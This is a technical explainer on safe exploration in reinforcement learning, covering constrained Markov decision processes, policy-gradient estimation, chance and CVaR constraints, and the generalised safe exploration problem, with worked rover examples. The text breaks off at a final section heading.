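# Generalised safe exploration as a constrained optimisation problem, and how policy-gradient methods handle it

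## The basic setting of reinforcement learning with safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping these trials within safety limits. An agent that does not yet know what is dangerous will sometimes do something dangerous, and on a physical machine, learning from the mistake does not undo the damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product, where some of the movements it tries could wreck the arm or the plant, or injure people working nearby.

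Researchers often treat safe exploration as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on a separate measure of harm. The classical formulation limits the expected harm over a whole run of activity, while the generalised safe exploration (GSE) problem, which Wachi and colleagues proposed in 2023, limits harm at every step. When a neural network controls the agent, a common approach is to use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour in small steps towards higher estimated reward. A drawback of these methods is that the estimates come from running behaviour that may be unsafe.

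### From decision process to constrained decision process

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At step h, the agent is in state s_h, picks an action a_h and receives a reward r(s_h, a_h). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run of H steps from a starting state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of picking action a in state s. If the policy is a neural network, θ stands for the network's parameters, and learning means changing θ.

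The return of a policy is the total reward it earns in an episode, averaged over all the chance involved:

J(π) = E[ r(s_1, a_1) + γ r(s_2, a_2) + … + γ^(H−1) r(s_H, a_H) ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of an immediate one. Achiam and colleagues sum over an infinite future with γ below 1, while others use episodes of fixed length with γ = 1. This choice changes what a given limit means, so limits from different papers are not directly comparable.

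A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a safety cost g(s, a), here a number from 0 to 1 that says how unsafe an action is in a state. The cost return J_C(π) is the same sum with g in place of r. Given a cost limit ξ, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ ξ.

A policy is feasible if it meets the limit, or every limit when there are several costs. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, is the standard treatment of the theory. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput, which minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. When there are few states and the model is known, linear programming finds the optimal policy. A learning agent usually doesn't know the model, and often doesn't know g either.

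### A rover with two routes

Rovers on unknown terrain are a common example in this literature. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), for instance, tests its algorithm on a rover that must explore an unknown map from a starting area known to be safe. A much smaller example is enough to show how a CMDP works.

Suppose a rover stands at its lander and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a rock outcrop. The direct route takes two steps, and the first crosses loose sand, with a safety cost of 1. A detour over firm rock takes four steps and costs nothing. With γ = 0.9 the direct route returns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the detour 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A policy that takes the direct route with probability p therefore has

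J = 7.29 + 1.71p and J_C = p.

If the cost limit is ξ = 0.2, the best feasible policy has p = 0.2 and a return of about 7.63. It drives onto the sand in one episode out of five but still satisfies the constraint, which limits only the average cost. Whether this policy counts as safe depends on the form of the constraint.

The optimal policy is also stochastic, which is typical of CMDPs and sometimes causes problems. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, found that following such policies could lead to random walks that explored poorly. They instead chose, from the actions the policy proposed, the one that scored best on safety.

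Subtracting a fixed penalty for sand from the reward cannot replace the constraint in the rover's case. The direct route is always better if the penalty is below 1.71 and always worse if it is above, so no fixed penalty makes p = 0.2 the single best choice. OpenAI's release page *Safety Gym* (2019) gives a related example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. A constraint lets the designer choose the acceptable collision rate and leaves the algorithm to adjust the penalty. The accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds that designers cannot work out the right penalty from the desired safety level before training starts.

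Even with constraints, someone still has to write the cost function, and a cost function that omits a hazard gives no protection against it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that critics see this as moving the problem rather than solving it. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and they conjecture that a cost such as "do not strike a human" would transfer between tasks better than a reward does.

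### Estimating a policy gradient from episodes

The policy gradient, written ∇J, is the direction in which to change θ to raise the return fastest. Computing it looks as if it should require a model of the environment, since the return depends on where each action leads. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the company's Spinning Up course, shows why it does not. The probability of a whole episode τ is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their derivatives vanish, and what remains is

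∇J(π_θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σ_h ∇ log π_θ(a_h | s_h) ]

where R(τ) is the total reward of the episode. Everything inside the brackets is something the agent can record or calculate. In practice:

1. Run the current policy for N episodes and store the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each action taken, compute how a change in θ would have made that action more likely.
3. Weight these directions by the reward of the episode and average over the N episodes.
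4. Move θ a small distance along the average, discard the episodes, and start again with the new policy.

Each policy that comes out of this loop is an iterate.

Suppose the rover takes the direct route with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single adjustable number that starts at 0, so p = 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability is then +0.5 for an episode on the direct route and −0.5 for a detour. The true gradient is 1.71 × p(1 − p), or about 0.43. A batch of four episodes with two of each route gives exactly the true gradient. A batch with one direct trip and three detours, which occurs a quarter of the time, gives −1.61, which has the wrong sign.

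The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return before weighting. The baseline is the return the agent should expect from its current state. Here it is 8.145, halfway between 9 and 7.29, and with it every possible batch gives 0.43. In real problems the baseline is itself an estimate, usually from a second neural network trained alongside the policy, so it reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. Counting only the rewards that come after an action reduces the noise further.

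The same method estimates the gradient of the cost return, using the episode's total safety cost in place of its total reward. Because the estimate comes from episodes the agent has run, the agent has to drive on the sand to learn its cost. Suppose the rover takes the direct route with probability 0.05 and the agent collects ten episodes. The chance that none of them touches the sand is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The estimated cost and cost gradient are then both zero, although neither true value is.

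Old episodes are a poor substitute for new ones, because a changed policy visits different states. OpenAI's chapter warns that the formula holds only for data from the current policy. An agent that keeps optimising on one batch can make the computed objective arbitrarily low while its performance collapses. Achiam and colleagues face the same problem with costs. To check that a proposed policy is feasible before running it, the learner must evaluate it using another policy's episodes, a hard task known as off-policy evaluation. Ray and colleagues conclude that learners that build no model of the environment and keep no store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

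### A safe final policy and safe learning

A safety constraint can apply only to the final policy or to every policy used during training. A rover that starts at p = 0.5 and ends at p = 0.2 has a feasible final policy, but it breaks the limit of 0.2 from its first batch onwards. A rover that starts at p = 0.05 and climbs to 0.2 without overshooting satisfies the constraint throughout. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) holds that safe exploration differs essentially from safe reinforcement learning in general because all the intermediate policies must be safe too. The paper considers deterministic environments and limits that no state may exceed, but the distinction applies equally to limits on expected cost.

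Whether a policy must be safe throughout training or only at the end depends on where the training happens. In a good simulator a crash does no damage, so only the final policy needs to be safe. Yang and colleagues point out that robotics and autonomous driving rarely have simulators that good, and that a policy trained in simulation must also be safe while it learns if it continues training on the real machine.

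An algorithm can fail to meet even the weaker demand if its guarantee covers only the average of its iterates. If the rover's policy swings between p = 0 and p = 0.4, the average cost is 0.2, which satisfies the limit, but training may stop at p = 0.4, where the cost is twice the limit. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) therefore argues for guarantees on the last policy, because people deploy a single policy and never the average. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stricter demand of safety at every time step of the learning process, and its method relies on prior knowledge of the system's dynamics and constraints to meet it.

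Moldovan and Abbeel made an early and influential argument for safe learning. Exploration algorithms of the time had strong guarantees, but the proofs assumed that the agent could get from any state to any other, so every mistake could eventually be undone. Most physical systems would break long before such an algorithm had finished exploring. Moldovan and Abbeel restricted the agent to policies from which it could, if recalled at a random moment, return home with at least a chosen probability. Enforcing this exactly is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can compute.

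One experiment tested this constraint on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars, using real elevation data and 15,000 time steps. The rover was scored on how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain. Without the constraint it scored 3,214, because it soon got stuck in a crater. With a required return probability of 0.98 it scored 7,680, and with 0.70 it scored 35,975. The safety constraint improved exploration here because the terrain had craters that could trap the rover. Where mistakes are reversible, a constraint of this kind doesn't help. Ray and colleagues object to this definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

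Dario Amodei and colleagues brought the argument to a wider audience in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They observed that common exploration rules either choose actions at random or treat the unknown as promising, without accounting for danger. Engineers often handle danger with a hard-coded override, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Amodei and colleagues thought a complete list of failures was unlikely for an agent running a power grid. They also expected some real-world exploration to remain necessary however good simulators become, and they suggested a shared suite of test environments containing avoidable catastrophes.

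Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, is a suite of simulated robot tasks with safety constraints, and many later experiments use it. A robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot can be Point, which moves in a plane and has one control for turning and one for driving; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; or Doggo, which walks on four legs. The clutter includes hazards (circles on the ground that the robot must not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins, and the layout changes at random every episode. In the 18 benchmark environments with constraints, the safety cost of a step is 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The environments set no cost limit, but Ray and colleagues chose ξ = 25 in their experiments, so a feasible policy may do something unsafe in an average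 of up to 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

Ray and colleagues score both demands by reporting the return and cost of the final policy, along with the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. A run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. Point and Car train for ten million steps, so even such a run contains 250,000 unsafe steps. As the cost rate's inventors acknowledge, a run that alternates between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compared algorithms only by the return and cost of the final policy.

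The Python interface that the original software used for its physics engine lost support after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on a maintained engine, kept the three robots, and added other robots, vision-only tasks and multi-agent tasks. The old tasks remain in use. For example, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the Point and Car robots in the first-level goal task, with eight randomly placed hazards.

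## What counts as a violation

Constraints differ in how strictly the limit must hold (on average, with a bounded probability of failure, or with certainty) and in the period it covers (a whole episode or a single step). The rover that crosses loose sand in one episode out of five meets its average limit, but it would violate a constraint that forbade crossing loose sand at all.

### Seven formulations

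*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common constraints. In the table, E and P are the average and the probability when the agent follows policy π. U is the set of unsafe states, 1(s_h ∈ U) equals 1 if the state at step h is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. Sums run over all H steps of an episode, with a discount factor of 1 to keep the formulas short.

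| Constraint | Formula | How firm | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected episode cost | E[Σ_h g(s_h, a_h)] ≤ ξ | average | episode |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σ_h 1(s_h ∈ U)] ≤ ξ | average | episode |
| Joint chance constraint | P(s_h ∈ U for some h) ≤ ε | bounded probability | episode |
| Expected step cost | E[g(s_h, a_h)] ≤ b_h for every h | average | step |
| Almost-sure episode cost | P(Σ_h g(s_h, a_h) ≤ ξ) = 1 | certainty | episode |
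| Almost-sure step cost, fixed threshold | P(g(s_h, a_h) ≤ b) = 1 for every h | certainty | step |
| GSE problem | P(g(s_h, a_h) ≤ b_h) = 1 for every h | certainty | step |

Some of these are special cases of others. Counting visits to unsafe states is the same as giving those states a cost of 1 and all others a cost of 0. A fixed step threshold is a variable one that stays constant, and the survey's example of one that must vary is a speed limit that changes during a drive. The joint chance constraint covers all the steps together, so a single unsafe step makes the whole episode count as unsafe. The list omits a separate cap on the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step, P(s_h ∈ U) ≤ ε_h, which control engineers often use to build joint chance constraints.

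The rover touches the sand at most once per episode, so its expected cost and its probability of a violation are both p. An average limit of 0.2 and a chance constraint with ε = 0.2 therefore lead to the same policy, with a return of 7.63. Tightening ε to 0.05 lowers the return to 7.38. If the rover must avoid the sand with certainty, it always takes the detour and gets a return of 7.29. The loss is small because the detour is nearly as good as the direct route. According to the survey, almost-sure constraints usually increase safety and reduce reward.

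An agent can meet an episode limit while breaking a step limit, or the reverse. Suppose the cost limit is 20 per episode and 0.2 per step. In a 100-step episode, an agent that has a cost of 1 on 20 steps and 0 on the rest meets the episode limit but breaks the step limit 20 times. In a 200-step episode, an agent that has a cost of 0.2 on every step never breaks the step limit, but its total cost of 40 exceeds the episode limit.

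The choice also affects learning. Wachi and colleagues found in their survey that algorithms with safety guarantees during training typically use almost-sure step constraints, while those that aim for safety only after convergence usually limit the total cost over an episode. A likely reason is that an agent can check a step constraint before it acts if it can bound the cost of the next action, whereas the episode's total also depends on everything the agent does afterwards.

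### Chance constraints

Suppose the cost limit is ξ = 20. Policy A incurs a cost of 18 in every episode. Policy B incurs a cost of 0 in 90 percent of episodes and 200 in the other 10 percent, for an average of 20. Both satisfy a constraint on average cost, but when B exceeds the limit, its cost is ten times the limit. An almost-sure limit of 20 on each episode's cost allows A and excludes B. A chance constraint P(C > 20) ≤ ε, where C is the total cost of an episode, does the same for any ε below 0.1.

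Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, also object that average constraints do not directly control rare events such as overloads. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider chance constraints particularly useful when failure is well defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

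The cap ε is the largest fraction of episodes in which a policy may violate the limit, while the failure probability δ of a learning guarantee is the chance that unrepresentative data led the learner to a policy that exceeds this cap. A policy can violate the limit in a fraction ε of episodes even when the designer knows everything about the environment. Lu and Yi's main theorem is that, given enough samples, their algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that violates the limit in at most a fraction ε of episodes.

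Chance constraints are harder to work with than average ones. An expected cost is a sum of contributions from individual steps, while the probability of exceeding a limit depends on how costs combine over the whole episode. Lu and Yi get round this by treating the unspent budget as part of the state, so that one set of estimated transition probabilities can certify any number of candidate policies. For a return within κ of the benchmark policy's, the number of samples they need grows in proportion to

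|S| |A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³κ²) + 1/((1 − γ)ζ²) ]

up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The safety margin ζ is the gap between the cap and the benchmark's own violation probability. With a cap of 5 percent and a benchmark that fails 4 percent of the time, ζ is 0.01 and 1/ζ² is 10,000. If the benchmark fails 4.9 percent of the time, 1/ζ² is a million. Lu and Yi also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. However, they assume that the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state as often as it likes, dangerous ones included. The theorem therefore concerns the safety of the final policy and says nothing about safety during learning.

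A chance constraint can make deliberate failure optimal. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision. One action uses no energy and always ends in an unsafe state. The other uses one unit of energy and ends safely half the time. If the agent must be safe with probability at least 0.25, the policy that uses the least energy on average picks the second action half the time and the unsafe action the other half.

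Schmid and colleagues propose minimising energy use only over safe episodes, because how much battery a quadcopter used before crashing doesn't matter. In their simulation of a delivery robot that had to succeed with probability 0.6, the standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. The new objective removed that incentive and cut the average energy use of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. This objective suits irreversible failures. When a violation is minor and temporary, such as an office getting a few degrees too warm, the designer may want to trade it off against energy use.

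### Conditional value-at-risk

A chance constraint counts violations but does not measure their size. If policy B's bad episodes cost 21 instead of 200, its violation probability would still be 0.1. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure widely used in finance, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. For α = 0.1 it is 18 for policy A, 200 for policy B and 21 for the milder version of B. The corresponding constraint is

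CVaR_α(C) ≤ ξ.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary average constraint, and as α approaches 0 it becomes a limit on the worst possible episode. Chow and colleagues use α for the confidence level, so their α = 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.1 here.

To calculate CVaR, a learner can use a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α }

For policy B with α = 0.2, the expression in braces equals 100 + 0.5ν when ν lies between 0 and 200. Its minimum is 100, at ν = 0, which is correct because half of the worst fifth of episodes cost 200 and the other half cost nothing. The formula contains only an ordinary average, which the learner can estimate from sampled episodes, and ν is one more number to adjust. Chow and colleagues adjust it along with the policy and a penalty weight, and prove that the process converges to a locally optimal policy. *Risk-Averse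 Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, for the policy and takes single gradient steps on ν and the penalty weight.

A policy that satisfies CVaR_α(C) ≤ ξ also satisfies the chance constraint P(C > ξ) ≤ α. If the cost exceeded ξ in more than a fraction α of episodes, it would exceed ξ in every episode in the worst fraction α, and so would their average, which is the CVaR. The reverse does not hold. Policy B meets the chance constraint with ε = 0.1 because its cost exceeds 20 in exactly 10 percent of episodes, but its CVaR at that level is ten times the limit. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) notes that CVaR is the tightest convex constraint that guarantees an individual chance constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses an even more cautious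 bound that needs only the mean and variance of the cost.

When α is small, most of the data carry no information about the tail. At α = 0.01, only one episode in a batch of 100 falls in the worst one percent. Tangri and Calliess find that CVaR estimates become unstable as the permitted violation probability shrinks.

In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) avoid estimating the tail directly by assuming that the episode's cost follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then about μ + 1.755σ. Two policies with a mean cost of 18 and standard deviations of 1 and 10 have CVaRs of about 19.8 and 35.5, so a CVaR limit of 20 allows only the first, while a limit on mean cost could not distinguish them. The assumption fails badly for a policy like B, which has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 60. The formula gives about 125, but the true value is 200. Tangri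 and Calliess also report that assuming a normal distribution underestimated the risk in their experiments.

### Replacing a chance constraint with an expected count

A common way to handle a joint chance constraint is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. Boole's inequality justifies this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. If K is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then

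P(s_h ∈ U for some h) ≤ P(s_1 ∈ U) + … + P(s_H ∈ U) = E[K].

The last equality holds because each probability is the average of an indicator that equals 1 when the step is unsafe, and these indicators add up to K. An agent with E[K] ≤ ε therefore violates the constraint in at most a fraction ε of episodes. Wachi, Shen and Sui call such a replacement a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy that satisfies the new constraint satisfies the original, but the new constraint may exclude some policies that the original allows. Their theorem is stated for the expected-step-cost formulation, although the proof is about the expected count. The argument works for step limits if they add up to no more than ε.

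The approximation can be very loose. Suppose an agent is unsafe for all 100 steps of an episode with probability 0.001 and safe throughout otherwise. The sum is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, but the true probability of a violation is 0.001. With ε = 0.01, the limit on the expected count excludes this policy even though its violation probability is a tenth of what the chance constraint allows. In general, E[K] exceeds the true probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in an unsafe episode. This factor is large when an agent stays unsafe for many steps, like a rover stuck in a crater. If each of the 100 steps is instead unsafe independently with probability 0.0001, the sum is 0.01 and the true probability is 0.00995. The sum and the true probability are equal when the first unsafe step ends the episode.

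Discounting can instead make the constraint too lenient. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe event at step 100 has a weight of about 0.37. If it happens with probability 0.02, the discounted count is about 0.007, which meets a limit of 0.01 even though the true probability is twice that limit.

Engineers also use Boole's inequality to divide a total risk among the steps. A cap of 5 percent over 100 steps becomes 0.05 percent per step, and over 10,000 steps it becomes 0.0005 percent. The per-step cap shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer, so for tasks without a fixed end, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses a method that does not rely on the inequality.

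*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) bounds the return lost by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to ε instead of limiting the probability of a violation to ε. A policy that violates the constraint with probability ε has at most εH unsafe steps on average, so its return cannot exceed that of the best policy with an expected count of εH. The loss is therefore at most v × ε × (H − 1), where v is the return gained per unit increase in the limit on the expected count, starting from ε. With v = 1.71, H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.7. The bound assumes that the policy's parameters can represent any way of choosing actions. At ε = 0 the two constraints are identical.

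### Noise and bias in the gradient

Despite this loss, researchers often prefer the expected count because its gradient is easier to estimate. Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of the probability of a wholly safe episode is

E[ G × Σ_h ∇ log π_θ(a_h | s_h) ]

where G is 1 if every step is safe and 0 otherwise. This is the usual policy gradient with G in place of the episode's reward. A single unsafe step wipes out an episode's contribution, however well the agent behaved in the rest of it. If each step is safe with probability 0.98, independently of the others, fewer than 2 percent of 200-step episodes contribute anything.

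The opposite problem appears once the policy is fairly safe. Almost every episode then has G = 1, and the estimate is mostly noise. Subtracting a baseline of 1 helps, but then only unsafe episodes contribute to the estimate, and these may be as rare as one in a thousand.

An expected count gives a separate signal at each step, so the learner can attribute to an action only the unsafe steps that follow it. Chen and colleagues bring some of this advantage to the chance constraint by estimating the probability that the agent will stay safe from the current step onwards. An episode then contributes up to its first unsafe step. They prove that this reduces the variance of the weights in the formula, but the proof omits the ∇ log π factor. They describe the broader claim about the gradient as an intuition.

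Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the choice between chance and cumulative constraints as a trade-off between noise and bias. Gradient estimates for the chance constraint are unbiased but noisy, while methods for cumulative constraints are less noisy but solve a different problem, which Chen and Paternain call a relaxation. That term is misleading because, with the limit they choose, the cumulative constraint is stricter than the chance constraint. Its exact solutions therefore satisfy the chance constraint but may earn less reward.

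Their compromise looks at windows of W consecutive steps and requires that

E[number of windows containing an unsafe step] ≤ ε.

Limiting the expected number of length-W windows that contain an unsafe step gives the expected-count constraint when W = 1 and the chance constraint when W = H, the episode length. By Boole's inequality, every window length in between also guarantees the chance constraint. But a longer window doesn't always bring the constraint closer to the chance constraint. One isolated unsafe step in mid-episode falls in six windows of length six, which makes the constraint six times as strict as with W = 1. For an agent that is unsafe throughout a 100-step episode, going from W = 1 to W = 6 reduces the number of unsafe windows only from 100 to 95.

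Chen and Paternain tested windows of six steps in Bullet-Safety-Gym, a suite of simulated robots. Depending on the task, a ball or a car had to run along an avenue without crossing its edges or speeding, circle inside a safe zone, or reach goals among obstacles. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and the target was a 0.95 probability of staying safe for the whole episode. The table gives the return at the end of training, followed by the share of episodes that were safe throughout.

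| Task | Single steps | Windows of six | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 373.8 / 0.60 | 379.9 / 0.87 | 3.1 / 0.61 |
| Ball, circle | 103.3 / 0.63 | 142.9 / 0.84 | 18.1 / 0.81 |
| Ball, reach | 0.93 / 0.66 | 1.48 / 0.80 | −0.66 / 0.76 |
| Car, run | 240.7 / 0.56 | 230.3 / 0.88 | 71.2 / 0.87 |
| Car, circle | 54.9 / 0.75 | 63.7 / 0.82 | 26.9 / 0.96 |
| Car, reach | 1.18 / 0.89 | 1.69 / 0.88 | 0.01 / 0.97 |

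Windows of six steps gave the highest return in five of the six tasks, but they never met the target of violations in at most 5 percent of episodes. Between 12 and 20 percent of their episodes contained a violation. Only the whole-episode constraint met the target, in two of the car's tasks, and in one of those the car earned almost no reward. Chen and Paternain write that windows of six steps beat single steps on both return and safety in every task, but their figures show exceptions for return in the car's run task and safety in its reach task.

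The single-step version was the least safe in five tasks, although in theory it guarantees the chance constraint. This is probably because the algorithm does not enforce the limit in the theorem. Instead, it gives the agent a bonus whenever the latest window is safe, and raises the bonus when fewer than 95 percent of episodes are entirely safe. The window length changes how the agent gets the bonus, but not the target. The experiments therefore compare training signals and do not test the conservative approximation.

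Chen and Paternain's "generalized safe reinforcement learning" differs from the GSE problem. Their constraint varies how many steps the learner judges together and allows a bounded probability of failure. The GSE problem requires g(s_h, a_h) ≤ b_h at every step with probability one and lets the threshold change from step to step. A policy that is safe in 95 percent of episodes meets Chen and Paternain's target but violates the GSE constraint. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) excludes chance constraints, CVaR constraints and the usual limits on expected cumulative cost from the GSE problem it defines.

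## The generalised safe exploration problem and what it covers

Wachi and colleagues proposed the GSE problem in the hope that one general formulation would let researchers pool their work on algorithms. The task is to

maximise J(π) subject to P(g(s_h, a_h) ≤ b_h) = 1 for every step h = 1, …, H.

The constraint applies to every episode of training as well as to the final policy. The safety cost g is unknown at the start. The threshold b_h can change from step to step, and the agent learns its value only at step h.

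Because the agent sees its state and follows a deterministic policy, it can treat the constraint as a check that a single action satisfies g(s_h, a_h) ≤ b_h. The check must succeed in every state the agent might reach, no matter how rarely that state comes up.

Learning the threshold so late can leave the agent with no way to comply. Suppose a car's safety cost is its speed in km/h divided by 100, and the car can change speed by at most 10 km/h per step. If it is travelling at 80 km/h when the threshold drops to 0.5, the lowest cost it can achieve is 0.7. Wachi and colleagues regard the fact that the agent may have no safe action as the problem's biggest difficulty, and consider the problem intractable without further assumptions, such as an emergency stop that is always available.

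### Turning an episode limit into step limits

An almost-sure episode limit requires the total discounted cost to stay within ξ in every episode. To turn it into step limits, the agent keeps track of the budget it has left. If steps are numbered from 0 and g_h is the cost at step h, the limit is

g_0 + γg_1 + γ²g_2 + … ≤ ξ.

Costs are never negative, so the running total never falls. The final total is therefore within ξ exactly when the running total is within ξ at every step. A cost at step h uses up only γ^h g_h of the budget, so dividing the unspent part by γ^h gives the largest cost the agent can afford at that step:

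b_h = (ξ − g_0 − γg_1 − … − γ^(h−1) g_(h−1)) / γ^h

The agent can calculate this one step at a time:

b_0 = ξ and b_(h+1) = (b_h − g_h)/γ.

The next threshold is non-negative exactly when g_h ≤ b_h, so meeting every step limit is the same as meeting the episode limit.

With ξ = 3, γ = 0.5 and a first cost of 1, b_1 = (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4. The threshold rises even though the agent has used part of its budget, because a cost at the next step counts only half as much. A cost of 1 at every step gives thresholds of 3, 4, 6, 10, 18 and so on. The limit has no effect here, since the discounted sum of these costs never exceeds 2. With ξ = 1.5, the same costs give thresholds of 1.5, 1 and 0, so the third step must have zero cost.

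Discounting can also make a limit ineffective late in a long episode. Wachi and colleagues list ξ = 20 and a safety discount factor of 0.99 among their settings for Safety Gym, where each unsafe step has a cost of 1. Under the formula above, a robot that is unsafe from the start can take 22 unsafe steps before breaking the limit. A robot that is safe for the first 161 steps has a budget of more than 100, which exceeds the largest possible discounted sum of its later costs. It could then be unsafe for the rest of a 1,000-step episode without breaking the limit. With γ = 1, the budget never grows, so this cannot happen.

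The conversion also depends on costs being non-negative. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car whose cost is the fuel it burns, with refuelling as a negative cost. The car's total cost for the journey could be within the limit even if the tank would have run dry halfway. They therefore require the running total to stay within the limit at every step, which they call an anytime constraint. When costs are non-negative and undiscounted, this is the same as requiring the episode's total cost to stay within the limit almost surely.

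### Why the policy must observe the budget

After the conversion, the actions available to the agent depend on how much of the safety limit it has already used, which the ordinary state s_h may not show. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. In the only state where the agent has a choice, going left earns a reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the episode. If the limit is ten units of damage, the best policy goes left ten times and then right. A policy that depends only on the state has the same probability of going left on every visit, so if that probability is positive, the agent may go left more than ten times. The only safe policy of this kind goes right immediately and earns the least reward.

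McMahan and Zhu prove that an agent that does not remember its past costs can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward, even in problems with one state, two actions and two steps. Suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, one action costs 1 and earns a reward of R, while the other costs and earns nothing. An agent that remembers the first cost can collect R whenever that cost was 0, which is half the time. Without that memory, it must always choose the action that costs nothing to be sure of staying within budget, so it earns R/2 less on average.

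Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, make the remaining budget part of the state. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented". The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm as it is:

1. Start each episode with a budget of ξ.
2. After every step, update the budget with the formula above and show it to the policy along with the ordinary state.
3. Pass on the usual reward while the budget is non-negative, and replace it with a fixed penalty once the budget is negative.

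If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected loss would stay within the budget with probability one, and the best such policy would solve the almost-sure problem. Computation requires a finite penalty, but Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best achievable value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows. When they trained a policy to balance a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high safety costs, but raising it to 10,000 or more produced new ones, which they attribute to numerical problems.

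Their experiments also show when the policy needs the budget in its state. On the double pendulum, a policy without it left much of the budget unused and did considerably worse at the task. On a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum, leaving the budget out did little harm. Test episodes there all began from nearly the same position, so the budget was similar at any given step. Including the budget in the state also lets one policy work with several limits. A policy trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within limits of 40 and 80 more reliably than one trained only on a budget of 60.

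Sauté RL is designed to satisfy the same kind of constraint as the GSE problem, but only for the final policy. During training, the agent learns from a penalty it receives after exceeding the safety budget. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address these violations.

McMahan and Zhu show that under almost-sure limits, a deterministic policy that tracks its accumulated cost always suffices, whereas limits on expected cost often require random choices. However, almost-sure limits make the best policy harder to find. Deciding at each step whether to incur a known cost for a known reward is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu use this to prove that their problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions. The GSE problem includes this case, so it is at least as hard in general, even for an agent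 that knows all the costs and rewards.

McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a 15-step problem. An approximate version, which rounds the costs and may therefore exceed the budget by up to 10 percent, solved 100-step problems in about two seconds.

### Running out of safe actions

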